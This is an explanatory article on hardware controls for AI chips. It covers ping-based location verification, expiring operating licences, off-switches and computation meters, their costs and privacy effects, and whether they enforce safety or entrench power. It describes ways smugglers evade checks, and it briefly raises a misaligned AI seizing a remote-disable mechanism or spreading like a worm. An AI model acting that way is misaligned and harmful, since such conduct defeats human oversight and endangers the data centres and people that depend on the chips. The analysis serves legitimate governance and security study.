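# Location checks, licences and off-switches in AI chips: safety enforcement or a tool of lasting control

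## AI chips as a point of control and two standards of success

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that trains and runs large AI models. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images. Around 2010, researchers began using GPUs for neural networks, the software behind today's AI. The American firm Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips by computing power. Its H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and its newer generations are called Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

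In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such export rules govern the sale and have little effect on a chip once it has left the seller. Some researchers and officials therefore want chip controls, which are features in a chip's circuits or software that let an outside party check where the chip is, decide whether it may run, or switch it off. Much of the literature calls them hardware-enabled mechanisms. People who fear that someone will build AI that nobody can stop tend to see chip controls as a means of enforcement, while those who fear a state or company that nobody can later remove from power tend to see them as infrastructure for such power.

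### Why training takes thousands of chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To train one, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images and other data and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion such operations a second, and they assume that it reaches 30% of that in a real training run. On those figures, a single H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4. Training it in ninety days would take about 8,700 chips and cost a little over $100 million at the paper's rental price of $5.60 per chip per hour.

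During training, the chips also have to work as one machine, constantly exchanging partial results, so developers link them with fast networks and usually keep them close together. It could become easier to spread them out. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though the largest models are still far harder to train this way.

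Training GPT-4 would take only a small share of a leading AI laboratory's computing capacity today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips needed to match a set of chips in peak speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with an uncertainty range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is roughly seventeen times the figure of two years earlier. About half of this capacity served users, and the rest went to research and training. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million. With one million, a laboratory could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

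### Who designs, makes and owns them

Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the computing power that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and China's Huawei 3%. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about 93% of the company's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

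Most chip designers send their plans to a contract manufacturer, and for the most advanced AI chips this is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC). TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include older and simpler chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the advanced market, which was about 90% in 2020. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds them, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot enter this business quickly, however much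 it is willing to spend.

AI chips also have few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that a small number of allied countries could, if they agreed, ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip left the factory with controls built in.

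It is unclear how long this will last. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in a single quarter of 2026. Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes chip controls feasible is getting shorter, while the stronger controls still need years of development. Export limits may speed this change by giving China a reason to build a supply chain without American firms.

### Why chips are easier to count than data or algorithms

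The technical ingredients of an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can make another at almost no cost, and the original owner cannot recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. A chip is a physical object, so only its possessor can decide who uses it, and while one customer's job occupies it, no other customer can use it.

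Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre of the kind that trained GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, and only around 140 centres of that size existed in 2023. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A regulator could therefore regulate AI chips without regulating phones, laptops or games consoles.

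Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It bases such figures on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its *AI Chip Sales* gives the usual margin of error as about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The count is rough, but it would be hard to put any number on the world's stock of algorithms.

Sales counts do not show where chips are now. Epoch AI's ownership data does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Such movement of exported chips to a forbidden place or user, usually called diversion, is the most immediate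 reason for wanting chips that can report on themselves.

Chip controls also work better against some dangers than others, because they mainly affect the training of the largest models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about two hundred times less than GPT-4. Researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's published Llama 2 Chat model with one GPU and $200. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed every year, so a dangerous model will take fewer chips to train next year than it did last year.

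### Firmware, keys, signatures and attestation

Chip controls would rely on parts that AI chips mostly already have. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Whoever decides which firmware a chip will accept has considerable control over what its owner can do with it, and chipmakers use cryptography to protect that control.

The basic tool is a pair of matching numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder signed this exact message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. With a sound signature scheme, forging a signature without the private key is infeasible in practice.

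Nvidia signs its firmware, and the H100 verifies the signature when it starts up. The chip can also sign messages, using a private key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU at manufacture. Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity or of the software it is running.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, describes the steps. Nvidia issues a signed certificate for each GPU's built-in identity key. The GPU measures its firmware, producing a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code changes, and combines it with the fused secret to derive another key, the attestation key. It uses the attestation key to sign a report on its firmware and driver. The checker uses Nvidia's certificates to verify the identity key, the identity key to verify the attestation key, and the attestation key to verify the report, which shows which firmware the chip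 has loaded. If an owner tampers with the firmware, the fingerprint changes, and so does the attestation key.

Cloud customers already use this machinery for purposes unrelated to arms control. It works with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs as well as the link to the main processor, and that a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation has passed every check. A hospital could therefore run a model over patient records on a rented machine without the machine's owner being able to read them.

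The protection has gaps that matter once governments want to rely on it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) observes that Nvidia's attestation requires trust in the vendor's keys and does not show where a machine physically is. A thief with the right signing keys could make a counterfeit chip pass as genuine. CNAS adds that firms do not normally design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who physically has the chip, which is the situation after a diversion.

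Three kinds of chip control build on these parts. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows. An off-switch is a mechanism that lets an outside party disable a chip, either by sending an order or by withholding a licence. A key holder is the person or body whose signature is needed to license or disable chips. Some of these controls could also benefit chip owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports would let honest buyers show that their chips have not gone to a forbidden customer, sparing them paperwork.

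### Two standards of success

Whether location checks, licences and off-switches in AI chips are a good idea depends on what a good transition to advanced AI would look like, and people who work on the question do not all have the same outcome in mind.

Under the uncontrolled-development standard, the transition succeeds if no one builds dangerous AI that no one can detect, limit or stop. Sastry and colleagues mention models that could help to design new pathogens, and future models that might pursue unintended goals and spread through networks like a computer worm. One developer in one badly run data centre could be enough to cause failure, so this standard puts great weight on how many chips a control covers. Even a control that reaches 95% of chips may miss those used to build dangerous AI.

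Under the durable-control standard, the transition succeeds if no state, firm or small group gains durable control, meaning rule that the governed can no longer remove. An elected government that can halt data centres does not fail this standard as long as voters, courts or other states could take that ability away. They might lose the means to do so, particularly if the government's opponents and the wider economy come to depend on computers that it can switch off. Sastry and colleagues, who favour exploring governance through computing power, warn that it could also "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

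A world could meet either standard and fail the other. If a single government licensed every AI chip and used that power to stop every reckless project, it might prevent uncontrolled AI, but there might also be no way to remove that government. If chips circulated freely and no authority could control them, nobody would rule through them, but there would be no way to stop the worm.

Sastry and colleagues sketch a scheme in which a chip stops working unless a government regulator periodically renews its licence, with the chipmaker administering the process. Suppose that a licence lasts thirty days and that a company abroad, with 20,000 of these chips, starts to train a model that its own engineers say they cannot control. The company turns inspectors away, and the local police will not act. The licensing government declines to renew, and the training run stops within thirty days. By the uncontrolled-development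 standard this is an excellent feature, since it works in a country where the licensing government has no courts or police of its own.

Suppose a small ally runs its hospitals and tax offices on the same chips, and its parliament is about to vote against the licensing government on a trade treaty. The licensing government would not need to send an ultimatum, because everyone in that parliament would know when the licences expire. At home, a leader who has cancelled an election could let the licences of newspapers and opposition parties lapse in the same way. The feature looks very bad by the durable-control standard. Ansari, who is mainly concerned with engineering, considers the main objection to remote disablement to be political, because many states will not accept a single point of geopolitical leverage over their computers.

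In both cases, the chip checks a signature and a date. Even someone who cares only about uncontrolled development has some reason for unease. Sastry and colleagues point out that hackers, or a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those of its makers), might take over a mechanism that can disable chips remotely and use it against the data centres that depend on it.

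## Checking where a chip is

Location verification is the mildest of the chip controls because it does not stop or slow a chip. It would help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export rules, detect diversion. Nobody knows how many chips are diverted. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives an estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites a newer estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.

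Researchers have proposed several ways to check a chip's location. The method they support most, called ping-based or delay-based verification, measures how long the chip takes to answer a message.

### Timing a signed reply

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and BIS wants to know whether they are still there. A landmark server, which sits at a known place, can exchange timed messages with a chip to work out the farthest away the chip could be. With a landmark in the same city, a check has four steps.

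1. The landmark draws a random number that no one has used before, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its own private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark multiplies half of the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

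The signature shows which chip answered, and because each challenge is new, the owner cannot reuse an old answer.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 2 ms, the signal had about 1 ms to travel each way, so the chip is within about 200 km of the landmark. A cautious checker can instead assume the signal travelled at the full speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. The limit then grows to 300 km.

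Now suppose the buyer has shipped the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. The challenge and reply must travel 5,000 km in total, which takes at least 25 ms in fibre and about 17 ms even in a vacuum. No change to the chip's software can shorten this. The Chinese mainland begins about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a valid reply in under 13 ms rules out the whole mainland, whatever kind of cable carried the signal.

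The buyer can still delay the chip's reply by holding it back or sending it by a roundabout route, but this only makes the chip look farther away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* therefore treats timing as one-sided evidence, in which a fast reply shows that the chip is near but a slow one does not show that it is far. A chip that answers after 40 ms might be in Shenzhen or down the road behind a congested router. An unplugged chip does not answer at all, so the check can confirm that a chip is where it should be but cannot find a missing one.

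Slow or missing replies can still be useful warnings. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists chips that stop reporting among the things a regulator could investigate. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may also mean that it has moved, although a new internet provider could cause the same change.

A smuggler might leave a helper computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer in the chip's place. The helper cannot produce the signature without the chip's private key, so it has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait the same 25 ms. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key, which would let the helper answer directly.

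It also matters whether the chip or the landmark server measures the delay. If the chip timed its own distance from, say, three Google servers, its owner could set up fake copies of those servers inside a private data centre. The chip would then conclude that it was 5 ms from Google, as Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus describes in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The trick fails if the landmarks do the timing or sign their messages.

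### How precise the estimate can be

Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere the circles overlap. The size of the overlap depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is.

The tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* show this. The researchers first timed connections between 30 reference points and a rented machine whose provider said it was in Sofia. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the overlap of the circles excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. They then timed connections between probes around the world and a rented Nvidia B200. One of the 169 probes that responded gave a physically impossible time, probably because its registered position was wrong, so the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The closest probe measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, so by the calculation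 above the machine was at most 79 km from it. An older GPU, which had no probe that close, was placed within 270 km of its declared site.

These tests timed the host machine's network connection without a signature from the chip, so they are evidence about precision but provide little evidence about security. Other results are in the same range. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a method for locating rented cloud machines, came as close as 22 km even when the cloud provider lied about the location. An implementation plan for chips, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites work that reached a precision of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and a similar figure in the United States with 450.

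Each extra millisecond in the round trip, including the time the chip spends signing, adds 100 km to the estimated distance. The implementation plan therefore has each landmark send about twenty pings and keep only the fastest. It also has landmarks ping one another over known distances to measure how long messages usually take in that region. A curve fitted to cover about 95% of those results gives a much tighter estimate than the speed of light alone.

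Calibration weakens the guarantee, however, because an owner with an unusually fast line could beat the typical times and make the chip look nearer than it is. IAPS mentions dark fibre, private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the ordinary internet. Only a limit based on the highest physically possible speed strictly guarantees that no one can make a chip look nearer. This hardly matters for Malaysia, where the margin is so wide, but it matters a great deal for Taiwan, because the strait is only about 130 km across at its narrowest. A landmark on the Taiwanese coast would need a reply in about 1.3 ms to exclude the mainland, and in less than 1 ms on the cautious assumption. The implementation plan calls for especially dense landmarks in Taiwan and South Korea.

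### GPS, inspections and paperwork

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare ways to check a chip's location. They conclude that only ping-based verification and physical inspection meet their requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They consider none of the alternatives secure enough, and think that some are also imprecise or hard for an outsider to check.

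GPS is by far the more accurate method, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. But the receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, and IAPS estimates that faking those signals can cost as little as $200. The signals also often fail to get through data centre walls. A newer European satellite service authenticates its signals, and the implementation plan suggests it as a supplement near difficult borders, where owners would have to install antennas.

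Owners' declarations of where their chips are can be cheap to collect and easy to repeat, but an outsider has to take them largely on trust. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an auditor could trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. A chip may pass from its designer to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of these documents can be forged. Avellar and Grunewald consider such checks useful mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

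A physical inspection is harder to cheat, though apparently not by much if the inspector only looks at the machines. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines actually run. A signed challenge would also help, since a replica has no key to answer it.

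Video tours cost less than visits, but an owner can stage them or now generate the footage with AI. Avellar and Grunewald think more highly of having an auditor ask at short notice for randomly chosen chips to be sent back, and rate this method's effectiveness as high. CSET considers mail-in inspections, which seem to be much the same method, not secure enough.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks did. This result comes from a model that must depend partly on the rate of smuggling, which is unknown. Inspectors are still needed, because a ping check only raises a suspicion and someone must then investigate in person. CSET therefore recommends using both methods.

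### What the check misses

CSET's researchers expect ping checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but believe that the method's "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high, but acknowledge that it offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing. This gap seems serious, because Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that investigations have found that diversion typically happens in transit. A chip stolen on the way to Malaysia would never respond to a landmark there, and someone would notice only if a registry showed the date by which it should have started responding.

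For this reason CSET wants a single body to know where every chip is meant to be and to check that it is there, even if the chip changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports. A chipmaker in that role would be reporting on its own customers and on the diversion of chips it had sold.

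Military and other sensitive data centres may be deliberately kept off the internet. Ordinary firewalls also usually block the incoming messages that the check needs, so owners have to let them through. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, points out that it allows periodic on-site audits where data centres are offline. This protects honest owners, but it also gives smugglers a plausible excuse when their chips don't respond, and testing that excuse takes a visit. If many buyers said they were offline, ping checks would lose much of their cost advantage.

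CSET's preferred design has the chip's firmware sign the challenge, using the attestation keys that recent Nvidia chips already have. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of the proposal, summarises the reasoning. Signing in ordinary software would be cheapest but least secure, while signing in dedicated hardware would be most secure but would do nothing about chips already in use. Firmware is a compromise, but some chips under export control lack the sealed area it relies on, so they cannot take part.

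The R Street critique also objects that a new communication path into this sealed area could expose the customer data it protects. The risk depends on the design. In the implementation plan, the GPU only signs requests, and the server's main processor handles the network connection and passes messages along. This adds less risk than connecting the GPU directly would, but an attacker can still probe firmware that signs requests from outside. An attacker could also flood the landmarks with traffic, which would prevent them from measuring anything until the traffic stops.

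### What it would cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reported a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

Most of the gap probably comes from the size of the landmark network. The 2024 report distinguished locating any chip anywhere from confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country, and urged chipmakers to start soon on the second, narrower problem. That can work with few landmarks, because accuracy to within 1,000 km is often enough. The later figure is for landmarks near major data centres around the world. It also assumes new servers, whereas an operator could rent small amounts of time on existing ones. Transformer presents the $1 million as the cost of the firmware update, in which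 case the servers would be extra.

A demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips gives some support to the lower end of the cost range. According to Transformer, it used the chips' existing ability to prove their identity, and its landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a pay-per-use computing service. The demonstration succeeded, so the basic scheme needs neither new chips nor specially built servers. However, it did not test the scheme against a smuggler, and rented landmarks have drawbacks. The implementation plan favours data centres connected directly to local internet providers, because the private networks of large clouds can add delay. The operator also has to be sure where a rented landmark is, because distances are measured from it.

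Even $12.5 million a year is about a hundredth of one per cent of what Nvidia's data-centre business took in during a single quarter of 2026. The CSET researchers, who according to the R Street critique considered networks of 39 to 500 landmarks, call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Following up the alarms may well cost more than raising them. If the system covered a million chips and one correctly located chip in a thousand failed its check in a given month, BIS would have a thousand false leads that month on top of the real ones. The implementation plan would reduce that number by raising an alarm only after suspicious readings over several hours or days. BIS is already short of staff and technology, and Avellar and Grunewald expect it to remain so even if Congress grants the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027.

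### What the owner gives away

The landmark's operator learns from one successful check which chip answered, the network address it answered from, the time, and the maximum distance it could have been from the landmark. The operator can infer that the chip was switched on and connected. If the chip sends a full attestation report with the signature, the operator also learns which firmware it is running.

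The check does not reveal the data on the chip, the model it is training or serving, or the customer using it. Timing alone does not show which building the chip is in. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours location checks, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip", which is true of a single check.

Many location checks together reveal more than a single check. IAPS points out that a regulator could detect large clusters of chips active in one region, infer that AI training is under way and roughly estimate the model's size. Combined with a registry of owners, years of results would show roughly how much computing power each company has, where it is and when it grows. Many companies treat this information as a trade secret, and some governments would treat it as a military secret. The network address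 can reveal more still. In the Sofia test, the researchers traced it to the Bulgarian telecoms company Vivacom without using the timing.

IAPS describes the scheme as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, and says it would not permit invasive, one-sided monitoring. The owner does have to cooperate, by opening the firewall and letting the chip respond. But that cooperation is not very voluntary if the law requires a response, or if the buyer loses its next shipment when a chip fails to respond. The check reveals the same information either way, and how much harm that information could do depends mainly on who keeps the records and for how long.

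### Whether it can work for millions of chips

Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist who works on AI, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that location tracking would not work. He writes that chips sit inside servers, often behind several layers of companies and networks, so tracking them all in real time would require vast infrastructure and a degree of international cooperation that does not exist. He adds that owners could route the pings through proxies or disable them, and that honest American firms would bear the expense and deal with false alarms while experienced smugglers carried on. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

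The claim about infrastructure is the weakest part of this argument, because ping-based verification does not follow chips in real time. If five landmarks each sent twenty pings a week to each of a million chips, the whole network would handle about 165 pings a second, a small load for even a modest set of servers. Reuters reported that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, and according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has a monitoring tool for its customers that can estimate location from message delays. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

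Hoefer is also wrong about proxies, at least while the chip's key stays secret, because relaying the pings through a proxy adds delay. He is right that an owner can disable the pings. The system then depends on people noticing that the pings have stopped and having the authority to act.

His better argument is that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company, or it could be in a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Both would pass the same location check, and neither chip has to cross a border. Identifying the user takes other methods, such as tracing the ownership of the companies that buy chips or rent time on them.

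## Licensing chips and switching them off

A location check can raise suspicion that a chip has been moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but it doesn't stop the chip from working there. If the chip needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, it would become useless within days or weeks without anyone having to find it, unless its new owner could obtain more licences or defeat the mechanism.

### From random number to countdown

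Suppose that the key holder is a regulator and that each licence lasts thirty days. A renewal has five steps.

1. The chip generates a new random number, and the owner sends it to the regulator.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a short message containing the random number and a limit, such as thirty days of running time or a certain number of operations.
3. The owner passes this signed message, the licence, back to the chip.
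4. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key and checks that the random number is the one it generated. It then adds the permitted amount to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip stops, or slows to a fraction of its normal speed, until a new licence arrives.

Like the challenge in a location check, the random number prevents reuse of an old response, so a licence issued for last month's number will not work this month. The owner cannot forge a licence without the regulator's private key.

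The messages can travel by any route, which is why some papers call the scheme "offline licensing". Ping checks cannot work in a data centre with no internet connection, but *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that the owner could email the regulator a list of the chips there.

### When contact is lost

A licensed chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Engineers could instead build a chip that runs until it receives a signed order to stop. An honest owner with a good connection would hardly notice the difference, but if contact is lost, the licensed chip stops when its permission expires, while the other keeps running.

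If a chip shuts down only when it receives an order, a smuggler can keep it running by disconnecting it from the network. Petrie (2025) therefore chooses licences in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, since nobody can reliably send a signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. A licensed chip stops when its meter reaches zero, whether its owner is a smuggler or a hospital whose internet cable has been accidentally cut.

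For the hospital, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, leaving time to restore the connection, send the messages by satellite or carry them on a storage device. This helps only while the power stays on, because in the 2025 design the meter returns to zero whenever the chip restarts. A data centre that lost power and its internet connection in the same storm could not use its chips again until it reached the key holder.

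The 2024 design copes better, because a chip can store several unused licences and load one after a restart. But the owner can also save up licences in case the regulator later refuses to issue more. Petrie suggests that before granting new licences, the regulator should demand an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

### How long a halt takes

At its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 chip performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in thirty days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 39,000 H100s running at full speed for thirty days. That is five times as many operations as the estimate for GPT-4, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report larger runs. At the 30% of peak speed that Sastry and colleagues assume for real training, the same run would need about 129,000 chips.

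Suppose the regulator learns on 1 March that the run is dangerous and refuses all further renewals. A chip whose licence ends on 2 March stops that day, while a chip that the owner renewed on the morning of 1 March runs until the end of the month. If the renewal dates are evenly spread, half the chips stop within fifteen days. The run may stall sooner because the chips depend on one another, but the owner could regroup those still running.

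In the worst case, the owner renewed every licence just before the refusal, and a cluster of 39,000 chips could still do the following amount of work.

| Length of licence | Most computation after a refusal | Licences per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations | about 1,800 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | about 260 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations | about 60 |

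With thirty-day licences, the owner could begin and finish the whole run after the regulator had said no. Weekly licences would still leave enough time for a GPT-4 training run at full speed. Daily licences would close most of this gap, but the chips would stop after one day without contact.

The largest developers have far more than 39,000 chips. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about sixteen hours at peak speed, or in a little over two days at 30% of peak. If OpenAI devoted all its capacity to a run of that size, a weekly licence probably could not interrupt it, and the regulator would have to know about the run beforehand to stop it.

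### A firmware version for chips already sold

Petrie intended the 2024 design to be the simplest version that a firmware update could add to existing chips. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last six to eight days at a typical 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts only a licence with a higher licence number than any it has used before, so the owner does not have to send a random number each time.

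The chip needs firmware checks at start-up, a way to block older firmware that lacks the licence check, and a small memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documentation suggests the H100 has all three. If a chip lacks the memory, it can use the random-number exchange instead.

It is less clear how much of this memory is free. The most secure way to record a used licence is to change a bit permanently, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. Sixty bits would last about five years with thirty-day licences, but only two months with daily ones.

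Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that the update could reach chips within a year. The work would probably be simpler than building the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because the firmware would not need to recognise what the chip was doing. Two years later, Ansari still lists hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research and development.

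Owners of existing chips would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases, and using attestation to confirm that the old firmware can no longer run. Smugglers would still have no reason to install it, so the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably already reached China would stay outside the scheme.

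### Checking circuits spread across the chip

A firmware licence relies on a single check, so an attacker who defeats it unlocks the whole chip. The 2025 design replaces that check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own meter. It also does a small job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's meter reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results become useless.

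An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they guard, whereas one successful attack is usually enough to compromise a computer system. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The main design stores only the key holder's public key on the chip, so the chip contains no secret worth stealing. Petrie also proposes adding blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, and some that use none, in case a quantum computer or a mathematical discovery breaks the main method. In the version without cryptography, the factory stores thousands of secret bits in a block, and a valid licence must contain the bits that the random number selects.

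Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that resisting physical attacks takes extra circuitry, and blocks spread over a chip have no single protective barrier around them. Attacks that extract secrets matter little for blocks that contain none, but the criticism applies fully to attacks that force a circuit into making errors. Petrie answers that forcing an error in one circuit is already unreliable, and an attacker would have to do it to thousands.

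The blocks would also complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could lock out honest owners. Each chip would need to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which Petrie expects to worry operators who keep their data centres offline for security. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so an operator could not easily tell whether anything else was leaving with them.

### Counting computation

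A meter that counts clock cycles measures roughly how long a chip has been running. That is enough to enforce an expiry date, but it can't distinguish a chip that serves a chatbot from one that trains a model of dangerous viruses. Laws tend to set thresholds in operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

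*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes giving each chip a budget of operations, which a national regulator or a treaty body would renew. If the budget were 2.6 × 10²¹ operations per chip a month, a company with 10,000 chips would need almost four months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator could ask what the company was doing at each of the three renewals.

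A meter could also count the data that moves to and from memory, the traffic between chips, or energy use. Heavy traffic between chips suggests large-scale training. The H100 already has counters for many of these quantities, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because the counters are meant for finding faults and firmware can access them. Meters could instead go in Petrie's security blocks or in a separate, sealed processor beside the AI chip. Comparing several meters would make cheating harder, provided that a mismatch carried a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current licence.

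Even a perfect meter records only its own chip's work. To find the size of a training run, someone has to establish which chips worked on the same model, add up their totals without counting duplicated work twice, and separate training from other work. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their training. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, so a limit set for large runs would hardly restrict it.

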